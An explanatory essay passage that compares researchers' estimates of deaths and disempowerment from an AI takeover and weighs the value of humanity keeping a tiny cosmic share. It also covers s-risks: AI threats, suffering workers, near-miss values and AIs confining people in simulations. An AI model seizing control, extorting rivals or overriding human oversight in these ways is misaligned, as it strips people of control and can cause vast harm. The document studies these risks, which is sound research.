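Christiano thinks a takeover is about as likely as not to involve billions of deaths. This fits the estimates he has given elsewhere of a 22 percent chance of a takeover and an 11 percent chance that most humans die because of one. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term and warns that most people could die.

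Levin expects outcomes to be much more extreme. He gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in a kind of zoo, an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also points out that hospitals can keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and that an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He expects human defences against a superintelligence either to work early or to collapse completely.

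Levin says his figures imply that about 89 percent of people would die in a takeover, but this number isn't comparable with Greenblatt's 50 percent. It seems to leave out every outcome in which fewer than 1 percent die. If half of humanity dies on average in his middle group, the calculation is

(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

The other 63 percent could also include takeovers that killed few people. If 29 of those 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, Levin's figure would become 33/66, or 50 percent, the same as Greenblatt's.

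Greenblatt and Levin also disagree less about extreme outcomes than it first appears, because Greenblatt's average of 35 percent could come from takeovers that kill 95 percent of people a third of the time and 5 percent otherwise. Levin's plane crash analogy is persuasive for a sudden attack on a society that can't recover, but less so if the AI stops killing people once it feels safe. Unlike a crashing plane, an AI that cares slightly about people has a reason to spare those who remain.

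Soares is the most pessimistic of the four, though even he doubted that he was more than 90 percent confident that people would end up dead. In response to Greenblatt's notes, he said that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, and that he was sceptical that the chance of aliens buying human minds was so high. He and Greenblatt therefore disagree mostly about what an AI would want, not about how a takeover would unfold.

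These numbers are judgements, not measurements, about an event that has never happened. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the overall risk at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for past events that could serve as a starting point for estimates, but warned that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

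The guesses also change easily. A commenter on Soares's essay first gave a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people. When asked why it was so high, the commenter lowered it to about a third, and later to 20 percent. Greenblatt and Christiano say that the exact number shouldn't much affect how hard people work to prevent a takeover, because even their lower figures would be unacceptable.

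### Who counts as dead?

All these totals also depend on what counts as death. Imagine 100 takeovers. In 25 of them, everyone dies and nothing of their minds survives. In 10, the AI alters people's minds so much that they become different people. In 30, it uploads everyone without asking, and in the last 35 people go on living in their own bodies. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the definition matters:

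| Who counts as dead | Takeovers in which everyone dies |
|---|---|
| Only people whose minds are gone | 25% |
| Also people altered beyond recognition | 35% |
| Also people uploaded without consent | 65% |

Under the earlier definitions, Greenblatt's figure would be 35 percent if the uploaded people came to accept what had happened to them, and Soares's would probably be 65 percent.

Definitions of extinction differ too. Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct if a takeover leads to every human being dead within 300 years, but not if people make an informed choice to die out or to become something very different. The commenter who kept revising the estimate didn't count an AI as killing people if it let them all live a normal lifespan and then ended human civilisation. If the AI did this by preventing any more births, Greenblatt would call it extinction, even though nobody had died early.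 He attributes much of his own later revision to uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

Greenblatt doesn't think counting uploads as deaths would change his totals much, because he expects an AI that bothers to save people to respect their wish to stay in their bodies. Gathering people into shelters would delay the AI about as long as scanning them all before they died. A commenter disagreed, arguing that stored minds would appeal to more buyers and that an AI could rebuild the Solar System later if a customer wanted it. The commenter also thought an AI might decide it knew better than people themselves what they would want after thinking for a month.

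Consent could also be hard to judge. An AI might offer people a choice between dying, living in a bare shelter and living as uploads with a thousand times the resources. Most might choose to become uploads, but only because the AI had taken away the life they had before. Storing people's minds and never running them again would leave them no better off than dead. Greenblatt agrees that permanently paused uploads count as deaths, but he expects an AI with any reason to run some of them to do so, because it would take so few resources. One commenter, however, thought that many religious people who hope their souls will live on would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens for a zoo.

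## What is a very small share worth?

If humans kept a billionth of the reachable universe, everyone alive today could own more than a hundred stars. Humanity would also have lost the other 99.9999999 percent. Some people would call that a wonderful outcome and others a catastrophe, mostly because they disagree about what the resources are for.

### What a billionth would provide

A billionth of Ord's 20 billion galaxies is 20 galaxies, with 10¹² to 10¹⁴ stars. Eight billion people sharing them equally would get 125 to 12,500 stars each. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, put the number of stars in the Milky Way at 10¹¹ to 10¹². Twenty galaxies of that size would give each person 250 to 2,500 stars, which is within the same range.

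| What humans keep | Total | Stars for each person alive today |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth | 20 million galaxies | 125 million to 12.5 billion |
| A billionth | 20 galaxies | 125 to 12,500 |
| A trillionth | A fiftieth of a galaxy | From one between eight people to 12 each |
| The Solar System | One star | One between 8 billion people |

Even the share in the last row is large by present standards. People now use an average of about 2,500 watts each. An equal share of the Sun's output would give each person 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, which is 2,500 times what all of humanity uses today. Someone who only wanted a long and comfortable life would hardly notice whether humanity had kept a billionth or a trillionth. Fusing the hydrogen in one average star would release enough energy to run a human body for about 10³⁵ years.

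The same share could instead support new people. *Superintelligence 8* gives Bostrom's estimate that the reachable universe could support 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. A billionth of it could support 10⁴⁹ such lives, or more than 10³⁹ for each person now alive.

Having only a small share matters more to anyone who wants to become much larger than a human. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, points out that only so much matter fits around one star, and that a mind spread over several stars would have to wait for signals to cross between them. Long after the stars have burned out, the remaining resources will dwindle, which limits how long people and civilisations of a given size can last.

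However, steady growth would soon use up even the whole universe. If people's energy use grew by 1 percent a year, owning everything instead of a billionth would let that growth continue for only another 2,100 years, even if they could travel instantly, though they would end up with a billion times as much.

### How much would humanity lose?

Suppose the population stays at 8 billion and people care only about their own lives. Going from today's 2,500 watts each to 125 stars each takes between 74 and 84 doublings, depending on how bright the stars are. Going from there to the whole reachable universe takes another 30. These numbers give three very different answers to how much of the possible gain a billionth would bring:

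| How value grows with resources | Part of the possible gain that a billionth brings |
|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | One billionth |
| By the same amount with each doubling | 70 to 75 percent |
| Not at all, once people live long and well | Nearly all |

In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's 2025 series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse score extinction at 0 and the future humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well at 1. If value is linear, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would score one 20-billionth. Twenty such galaxies would score a billionth, so the best possible outcome for disempowered humans would be almost indistinguishable from extinction on this scale.

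A person with linear values would take some alarming gambles. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed utopia confined to the Solar System with a gamble that has a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 percent chance of extinction. Under linear values, the gamble has a far higher expected value. Even if the utopia had 20 galaxies, the gamble's expected value would be about 10,000 times higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this can make linear views seem fanatical.

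A billionth of the resources is enough only if value levels off as humanity's own achievements grow, rather than as the total across all civilisations grows. Suppose the total is what counts, and the universe already contains a million civilisations as large as ours could ever become. Humanity's contribution then covers such a short stretch of the curve that the stretch is almost straight. The last galaxy humans settle adds practically as much as the first, and losing nearly all of them means losing nearly all the value humanity could add. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it rather implausible that value depends on humanity's achievements alone, but this view fits how most people think about their own lives, since they don't decide how much their children's happiness matters by estimating how much happiness exists elsewhere in the universe.

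On a linear view, owning the universe wouldn't be enough either, because people might use it badly. In one of Forethought's toy models, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each factor can take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future reaches only about 3 percent of the maximum. If that is what humans would have achieved, a takeover loses about 3 percent of the best possible future's value, and less if the AI does something worthwhile with the resources it takes.

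### Why permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to permanently and drastically ruin its chances of a good future. Ord's *The precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition requires anyone to die. Extinction qualifies because it destroys all of that potential, but so does permanent disempowerment, which destroys nearly all of it and, unlike a dark age or an ordinary tyranny, leaves people no way to recover.

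If humanity's potential is the chance for people to live long and well, 20 galaxies would leave it intact. But people may also value deciding their own future, and they would have lost that however comfortable they were.

Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AIs. If AIs took over and built something as good as humans would have built, it isn't obvious that a catastrophe would have occurred. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) similarly argues that an AI which disempowers or kills humanity will probably go on to build its own civilisation, so calling the takeover bad in the long run requires judging that this civilisation would be worse than a human one.

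People disagree about that judgement too. A contributor to *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, in which a future run by AIs might seem empty of everything people care about, with the hope for a "worthy successor" that is radically different from us. Someone with that hope could count humanity's permanent disempowerment as a success if the right AI took over. That condition is hard to meet with a misaligned AI, because nobody chose its aims for their value.

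#### Shulman and Soares

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked with Bostrom, commented to Soares that most people care more about whether their families will be killed than about distant galaxies. He noted that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that everyone would almost certainly be killed. Shulman said that if that was false, it was like climate activists claiming that missing the latest emissions target would soon kill everybody.

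Soares agreed that he shouldn't talk about humanity dying if he meant that it would be confined to the Solar System with primitive technology. But he thought that outcome unlikely. Shulman replied that he was thinking of a small share of resources, which needn't involve either restriction.

Neither man cited evidence about what people want. A survey could ask people to choose between a guaranteed billionth of the reachable universe for humanity and a coin toss that gives humanity all of it on heads and kills everyone on tails. Anyone with linear values would toss the coin, but probably few others would. Soares could answer that people would choose differently after long reflection, which no survey could test.

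### Nesov's case for a small share

Nesov thinks permanent disempowerment is the likely result if AI companies stay on their present course. He expects training on human writing, or partly successful attempts at alignment, to leave AIs with at least a slight concern for humanity. He compares this concern to how humans would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't want it to die out or suffer if they could prevent this safely and with almost no effort.

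Nesov also expects the survivors to live well. Humans treat farm animals badly because they want meat and eggs. A mature superintelligence would want nothing that humans produce, so it would have no such reason to mistreat the survivors. Improving their lives would mostly take knowledge and good design, which it would have in abundance. Nesov expects it to be generous with everything except matter, because matter is the only thing it would have to give up.

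Nesov guesses that humanity has about a 2 percent chance of getting a significant part of the cosmic endowment, a 20 percent chance of extinction, a 1 percent chance of a future warped against what people would want on reflection, and a 77 percent chance of permanent disempowerment with a decent life. The 1 percent seems much too low. An AI that bred people to approve of it, or held them to the morality of the 2020s, would be warping their future in this sense, and Nesov's argument gives little reason to think that an AI with a slight concern for humanity would rarely do such things.

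A commenter objected that Nesov's outcome depends on a fragile balance, because an AI that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, and one that valued them slightly more would give them real power. This would be a serious problem if humanity's share rose smoothly with the AI's concern. But if a small share is enough to satisfy the AI's concern, the AI never gives more than that, however much it cares, so a wide range of AIs could produce Nesov's outcome.

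Another commenter pointed out that an impatient AI might turn the living world into computers before it saved anyone. Nesov accepted that a stingy AI could even skip uploading and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be human in the first new society. Everyone alive today would die, but what he calls the future of humanity would continue. Nesov counts this as a form of survival, but Shulman would count it as one of the disasters because his argument is about the people alive today.

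The two concerns also conflict over whether to build such an AI soon. Nesov asks why humanity should accept a very small share of the universe within ten years if it could wait a thousand and perhaps keep much more. That wait would put only one galaxy in five million out of reach, so on a linear view even a tiny improvement in the odds would justify the delay. But people alive today would miss the longer lives that AI might give them. Nesov suggests freezing the dead so that later generations can revive them. A commenter doubts that the person who woke up would be the one who had died.

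### Dividing the universe on purpose

The same arithmetic could help people with different values agree. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI told to do whatever is morally right. It discovers that the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It would then convert everything it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Everyone would probably die, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently.

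Bostrom would prefer to reserve the Milky Way for humans and other animals and convert the other galaxies to producing pleasure. Humanity would get one galaxy to flourish in for billions of years, and by his count a hundred billion would still go to pleasure. He admits that anyone who prefers this is not putting morality first unconditionally, but he thinks they can still give it great weight.

Haggstrom disputes this. He argues that the other galaxies are the same whichever option Bostrom picks, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. There, the reserve might support 10²⁴ flourishing beings, where hedonium would have supported 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He thinks choosing the reserve would be far worse than every immoral act ever committed on Earth, and that pointing to the other galaxies is like excusing a murder because 7 billion other people are still alive. He admits that he would also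 prefer the reserve.

Haggstrom is right that a linear morality can't approve of the reserve, however many galaxies lie outside it. Bostrom's proposal makes more sense as a compromise between that morality and people's wish to live. Baum and Owe defend a division of this kind, in which people preserve Earth and its surroundings for existing life and optimise the rest of the cosmos for some moral value. They leave open whether the boundary should enclose the Solar System or the whole Milky Way. They note that life from Earth has so far done little outside the Solar System apart from sending five probes, so life confined there would give up little of its present way of life. It would still lose any chance to spread. They find the case for such a division strong but not conclusive.

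Digital minds might also have a claim to the rest. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom observe that human biology limits how long people can live, how much joy they can feel and how much they gain from extra resources, and that digital minds may not have these limits. Ignoring digital minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, but respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. For example, if every mind got an equal share and digital minds made a trillion copies of themselves for each person, humans would be left with about a trillionth. A reserve of fixed size for humans would prevent this and still leave digital minds with nearly everything.

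Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies the same idea to disagreements among humans. Most people might want a utopia by common-sense standards, and a minority might want as much total welfare as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, each side gets almost everything it wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend giving small shares to all easily satisfied views, since very few resources could achieve a future that each view considers close to the best possible.

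### When a division fails

This kind of bargain depends on one side being easy to satisfy. If both sides have linear values and want different things, splitting the universe in half gives each half of what it wanted. Both can get more than half only if the same resources serve both sets of values. For example, people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might together create beings that are both blissful and wise. Forethought thinks this is unlikely when each side has a very specific idea of the best use of matter. Even similar views can be hard to reconcile. Two people may agree that worship matters most but worship different gods.

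Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes an exception. Suppose a million equally rich people each value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a shared good that benefits everyone. If each spends one unit on simulations, each gets 1,000 units of value. If they all spend it on the shared good instead, each gets a million. Pooling works here because there are a million people and each prefers simulations by only a factor of a thousand. Pooling would do little for disempowered humans, though. An AI that owned a billion times as much as they did would gain almost nothing from their contribution, so it would join only if it already valued the shared good nearly as much as its own favourite project.

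Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that even rivals with linear values can often expect more from compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. If two equally strong sides would destroy a tenth of everything by fighting, each can expect 45 percent from a war and 50 percent from an even split. But each side's share would depend on its strength. Humans with a one-in-a-million chance of winning could expect to get roughly a millionth through bargaining, and an AI that had already won would have no reason to offer them anything.

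A division can also fail because one side condemns what the other does with its part. Some environmental philosophers think that people should leave the stars and planets in their natural state. A small reserve could not satisfy them, because one galaxy is only one 20-billionth of what they want to protect. Baum and Owe doubt this view, because Earth seems far more valuable than any dead planet and turning other worlds into Earths seems clearly good. A small reserve also could not satisfy someone who feared that the AI would fill the other galaxies with suffering. Forethought warns that, under majority rule, a majority might also ban things that it doesn't care about but that a minority values highly.

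The easily satisfied side might also change its mind. Forethought notes that people who bargained now might get most of what they wanted from goods that soon satisfy them. Once they were extremely rich, their remaining wishes could grow in proportion to resources and might be selfish. A person who would gladly accept 125 stars today might therefore regret the deal after a million years.

### Could humans keep their share?

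After a takeover, humans couldn't enforce their claim to anything, so they would have to rely on the AI to restrain itself, which it could do very reliably. Forethought describes how an AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. The AI's makers give it that goal, put it in charge of all military and police machines, and store copies of it in several places. They periodically reload an original copy to check that later versions haven't drifted. Two countries could similarly make a permanent treaty by building it into both their armies and letting each side inspect the other's AIs.

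Disempowered humans would have no army that could be designed to uphold a treaty. But an AI that cared about them slightly might bind itself anyway, to protect that concern from later changes in its goals. This would preserve bad terms as well as good ones, so people would need to get the terms right at the start.

Distance and defence might also protect a share. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers a future in which a defended star system is very hard to capture. The first owners could then keep what they had forever, unless they gave it away or traded it. This would protect humans only if they controlled their own defences, and an AI that worried about what humans might do would probably keep that control for itself.

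Humans could hardly expect their share to grow. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company that seized the unclaimed resources of the Solar System could gain about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth, and outgrow its rivals without a war. After a takeover, the AI would be the one seizing unclaimed resources. Once it had claimed the other galaxies, humans could get more only by trade or as a gift. They might be able to trade distant galaxies for nearby ones, since people may care where they live and the AI may not.

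The figure of 125 stars each assumes that humanity's share is divided equally, but the AI might deal with a single government or person. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with his own copies. Such a ruler would never die, so no successor could undo what he did. If he held humanity's 20 galaxies, most people would own nothing even if the AI kept its promise in full.

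The AI would also have a reason to limit what people invented. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future*, Jordan Stone argues that a few technologies could destroy a galaxy. Examples include self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. The danger grows with the number of independent groups. If humans settled a trillion stars, and each settlement had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in any century would be about 63 percent.

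A commenter on Stone's essay answered that probes flying away from each other at nearly the speed of light could escape any disaster behind them, and that the expansion of the universe will cut off our group of galaxies from the rest in 100 to 150 billion years. A disaster would therefore leave some of the AI's territory untouched, but it could still destroy far more than the AI gave up by sparing humanity. An AI that tolerated humans because keeping them took few resources would want to rule out such a disaster.

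Nesov suggests that a superintelligence could make humanity harmless by denying people direct access to the physical world, perhaps by running them inside a simulation. He stresses that this needn't change how they think or what they can imagine. They could invent anything they liked there, but they couldn't independently check how much of their share the AI was giving them.

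## What harm could the same resources do?

If a billionth of an AI's resources is enough to create a small utopia, it is also enough to cause enormous suffering, so an AI with even a faint wish to hurt people could hurt them badly. An AI could also cause suffering as a side effect of other work, to carry out a threat, or because it was mistaken about what was good for people.

A commenter on Soares's essay asked Christiano why a misaligned AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to the wishes of weaker creatures wouldn't devote another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer, or to enjoying power over others. From a purely selfish point of view, the commenter might prefer the AI to kill everyone. The commenter also worried that people who read Christiano's estimate of a 50 percent chance of death would imagine long and happy lives in the other half of cases.

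Christiano found it totally plausible that an AI would care about humans in ways that conflicted with what those humans wanted, and his 50 percent estimate already included AIs whose wishes were incompatible with human survival. But he didn't think misaligned AI accounted for most of the risk of extreme suffering, and he wasn't sure an AI takeover would raise that risk at all.

### The scale of cheap suffering

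A billionth of the Sun's output is 4 × 10¹⁷ watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a digital mind needed the same amount, this power would run 2 × 10¹⁶ minds at once, about 2.5 million times the present human population. Suppose 100 billion people have ever lived, for 30 years each on average. In about 80 minutes, the digital minds would together live through as many years as all those people combined.

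*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, about as many as the Sun's whole output could power at 20 watts each. A billionth of the reachable universe contains at least a trillion stars, enough for 10³⁷ minds at that rate. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so the true number may be much lower, but even a thousandth of that would be 10²⁴ times the present human population. Nobody knows whether digital minds could suffer. If they couldn't, an AI would need living bodies to cause suffering, and these use at least five times as much power.

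Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. This could happen even if most minds were happy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, gives the example of 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that also contains 10³⁵ happy ones. In a net suffering outcome, by contrast, Sotala and Gloor require miserable lives to outnumber happy ones. After a takeover, an AI could cause a net suffering outcome with only a billionth of its resources if it used the rest for things that feel nothing, such as paperclips.

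In one respect, an AI would give up even less to harm people than to spare them. Keeping Earth livable would require it to hold back its industry for perhaps a month at the worst possible time, while tormenting people would only require it to record their brains and run the copies later. Running one copy of everybody alive would use 160 gigawatts, a fifth of what their bodies need. An AI racing a rival might be unable to accept a month's delay, but it could still run the tormented copies after the race. The only way to treat people well with as few resources would be to run them as happy uploads.

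### Suffering as a by-product

An indifferent AI doesn't want anyone to suffer, but it has no reason to prevent suffering either. Althaus and Gloor say that such an AI would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its aims. It would also take Earth's sunlight for a slight benefit, and having abundant resources wouldn't prevent either harm.

The researcher Tobias Baumann classifies suffering of this kind as "incidental". He distinguishes it from "agential" suffering, which somebody causes on purpose, and "natural" suffering, such as that of wild animals on planets nobody has visited. DiGiovanni adopts this classification in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*.

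The AI might build workers that feel pain. Sotala and Gloor argue that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that it may be the simplest way to do so. They also suggest that the workers might feel little joy, drawing on a theory by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson. In her theory, negative emotions push people towards specific responses, such as running when afraid, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, through which people gain skills and friends. An AI that assigned every worker its task would need the specific responses but might have no use for play.

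Evolution's use of pain is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Evolution could only modify animals that already existed, whereas an engineer could design a robot that detected damage and moved away without feeling anything. Soares argues that human kindness depends on quirks of the brain, and pain may too. But no one knows which machines can feel. Sotala and Gloor point out that an AI that doesn't care about suffering is likely to create huge numbers of suffering processes by accident if very simple processes can suffer, but fewer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

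The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", which would always feel good but feel better when things went well. In Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Brian Tomasik says he remains very confused about whether such minds are possible. Even if they are, he doubts our robot descendants would create them out of kindness. An indifferent AI would choose them only if they worked at least as well as minds that suffer.

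Simulations could also contain minds that suffer. An AI might study human psychology by running simulated people through various situations and then deleting them, a possibility Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence*. Sotala and Gloor add that it might simulate the history of life on Earth to estimate how many other civilisations exist, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals. DiGiovanni explains that more detailed simulations would give better forecasts but be more likely to contain conscious beings. The acausal trades that might save humanity depend on predicting distant civilisations, so an AI making them would have a reason to run such simulations.

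An AI that left humanity a billionth of its resources could use far more than that in ways that cause suffering as a by-product. If a millionth of everything it built consisted of suffering workers, they would use a thousand times humanity's share. The AI might still treat humans well if it cared only about people. Even an AI that disliked suffering might accept it to save time. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. At that rate, a week spent designing painless workers would lose about 6 × 10¹⁹ potential lives, so an AI that wanted as many happy lives as possible might not wait.

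The desire for efficiency can also reduce suffering. Ben West, whom Sotala and Gloor quote, calls people "not evil, just lazy". People keep animals in factory farms because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, and they might stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. An indifferent AI would likewise stop using workers that suffer once it found a more efficient alternative.

Althaus and Gloor accept that an AI could also create happy minds by accident, but they expect the harm to matter more, partly because they think more arrangements of matter produce strong suffering than produce something people value highly. This is convincing if a good life needs friendship, freedom and a history, but less so if pleasure alone is enough, since pleasure may be no harder to produce by accident than pain.

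### Threats that an AI carries out

An AI that gains nothing from suffering might still threaten to cause it. Suppose it demands a share x of the reachable resources from a rival that cares about suffering. If the rival refuses, the AI uses a share c of its own resources to torment minds. Let p be the chance that the rival gives in. The threat is worth making if

p·x > (1 − p)·c

Suppose carrying out a threat would use a billionth of an AI's resources, and the AI would gain a ten-thousandth if its rival gave in. The threat would be worth making if the chance of the rival giving in were more than about one in 100,000. The AI could therefore gain from threats that almost always failed, and it would carry out nearly all of them. If causing the threatened suffering used a tenth of its resources, the rival would have to give in more than 99.9 percent of the time. So abundance makes threats more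 attractive, because carrying them out takes a smaller share of the AI's resources.

Once the rival has refused, the AI gains nothing directly by tormenting anyone. It might do so anyway to make its next threat believable, or because it had committed in advance to carrying out its threats. DiGiovanni notes that both sides would prefer a deal, but that human enemies often go to war in the same situation. Each side may hide how strong it is, for example, or be unable to make promises the other can trust. Superintelligences might be better at solving these problems, though nobody knows whether they could solve them completely.

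The best defence is to be known for never giving in, since p is then zero and the threat isn't worth making. Caring less also works, because nobody can extort an indifferent AI by hurting humans. But if an AI cares slightly, and would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people happy, a rival could demand nearly that much. Threatening the 8 billion people concerned would take far less than a billionth. Sotala and Gloor similarly warn that if an AI is designed to fall back on reducing suffering when its main goal fails, other AIs could create suffering to control it.

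In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives threats as one reason someone might harm a powerless group of humans. The AI could make the threat itself, or someone else could pay it to carry one out. He thinks the result would probably be worse than death. The most likely targets of such threats are civilisations that would pay an AI to spare humanity, because their offers show that they care. They could reduce the danger by offering only enough to compensate the AI for its delay and refusing to pay more to prevent cruelty.

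Another commenter on Soares's essay thought that threats by an AI at war with humanity were a substantial source of s-risk. Christiano expected AIs to use threats mainly as a deliberate tactic, not from a learned instinct. An AI that threatens people tactically has less reason to continue once it has won, but it might still carry out an old threat if it had committed itself to doing so.

### Is a small wish to harm as likely as a small wish to help?

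Christiano's reasons for expecting slight kindness also apply to slight cruelty. Training would do little to remove an AI's willingness to spend a trillionth of its future resources on hurting people, and an AI with many drives is more likely to have a cruel one. The earlier AI with a thousand independent drives had a 63 percent chance of at least one kind drive. If each drive also has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being cruel, that AI has about a 10 percent chance of at least one cruel drive and about a 6 percent chance of having both a kind drive and a cruel one.

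An AI with both kind and cruel drives could act on both. It could give everyone alive a comfortable life while tormenting copies of them, and still use almost none of its resources. To prevent this, its kindness would have to be strong enough to stop it from acting on the cruelty at all, not just stronger than the cruelty.

Cruelty is probably the rarer drive, though. Christiano thinks the pressures that made humans spiteful are much weaker in AI training, because an AI usually gains nothing from spite. The commenter replied that an AI might learn spite by training against other AIs, or that developers might produce it by trying to teach fairness or justice. DiGiovanni also cites research on how training might favour a preference for harming others.

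Spite can be an advantage when only relative success matters. Suppose two AIs each have 10 points, and one gives up a point to take 3 away from the other. It wins 9 to 7, so developers who keep the higher scorer keep the spiteful AI. In a contest among a hundred AIs, hurting one rival this way would leave the spiteful AI behind the other 98. Developers could therefore avoid much of the pressure toward spite by rewarding absolute scores or using large groups of competitors.

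A desire for revenge may be a greater danger than a desire to hurt people at random. DiGiovanni observes that few people want others to suffer indiscriminately, but many think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter them. An AI could learn this attitude from human writing. He mentions Bing's chatbot, which showed vengeful tendencies in 2023. A few angry messages are no better evidence of lasting goals than a few kind ones, and Zhou and Ackerman's models did worse work for harmful causes. But developers who try to remove cruelty from an AI might leave its desire for just punishment in place because they share it.

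Greenblatt thinks that an AI might develop goals about humans because they feature so heavily in its training, and that some of these goals could be bad for people. He considers this unlikely, since an AI that reflected on its values would probably stop caring about the exact condition of the people who happened to be alive. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would hold a lasting grudge against humanity. But the argument from spare resources depends on the AI staying kind to existing people, and the same reasoning gives equally good reason to doubt that it would.

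Greenblatt gives an 8 percent chance that many people die because AIs want to kill or change them, about a quarter of the 35 percent chance he later gives that AIs care enough to keep people alive. The 8 percent isn't the chance that AIs are cruel, because an AI can want people dead without wanting them to suffer. Greenblatt says such goals could make the universe somewhat worse than an empty one, though probably much less bad than one optimised for suffering.

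An AI with completely alien values would probably show little kindness or cruelty, while one with values copied from humans would probably show some of both. Christiano's view that an AI may keep human kindness without human spite is reasonable, because developers reward helpfulness and try to prevent abuse. Those efforts might make cruelty ten or a hundred times rarer than kindness, but nobody has shown that it would be rare enough to ignore.

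### When caring goes slightly wrong

AIs with nearly human values might cause the most suffering, even if no AI ever wanted to hurt anyone. An AI that only wants paperclips has no particular interest in minds, but one that wants happy people will create or preserve minds, which may suffer if the AI has misunderstood happiness. Tomasik discusses such "near misses" on his website, Reducing Suffering.

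In Tomasik's simplest example, a stray particle from space reverses the sign of an AI's goal, so an AI that was supposed to bring about what humans value does everything it can to bring about the opposite. He calls this a toy example, and error-correcting memory could prevent that particular fault, but human mistakes are harder to rule out. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign meant to describe a fraudulent email as illegitimate but wrote "legitimate". A reply of gibberish would have done no harm. In DiGiovanni's example from machine learning, OpenAI was training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but because of a bug, the model learned to produce as much of that text as possible.

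Less extreme errors seem more likely. Tomasik imagines an AI that tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but gets their brains slightly wrong, so they have depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each would suffer much less than a mind designed for torment, but there would be a vast number of them.

An AI could also keep people alive when they would rather die. Sotala and Gloor mention a study of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom judged that being unable to get out of bed, or depending on a feeding tube, would be worse than death. People don't always predict correctly how they would feel in such a condition. But an AI that valued human survival and ignored human experience would not let them die even if they still wanted to after experiencing it, and could keep them alive that way for a billion years.

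Or the AI might learn a value that people now reject. In Victorian London, some doctors opposed anaesthesia during childbirth because they feared it would cause improper sexual dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that an AI with today's values could likewise preserve our moral errors, and that many societies still don't give priority to preventing suffering. For instance, some people love wild nature without worrying about how many animals starve or are eaten alive. DiGiovanni notes that anyone who spread wildlife to other planets out of that love could repeat the suffering on each one.

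Sotala and Gloor warn that if an AI gave every living person a planet or a galaxy with no rules, some people would almost certainly use it to be cruel. If everyone had 125 stars and one person in a million wanted to torture minds, those 8,000 people would together own a million stars, enough to run 10³¹ minds. To prevent this, the AI would have to interfere with what people did with their share.

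#### Is a little caring worse than none?

According to Tomasik, the risk of a near miss is highest somewhere between no attempt at alignment and perfect alignment. An AI that no one has tried to align has no interest in human values and can't nearly achieve them, while a perfectly aligned AI doesn't miss. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of either 0 or 100 percent. AIs that care slightly about humans are likely to fall in the range where the risk is highest. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) makes the general point that measures against one kind of disaster can make another more likely. Teaching an AI to care a little more might lower the risk of extinction and raise the risk of a near miss.

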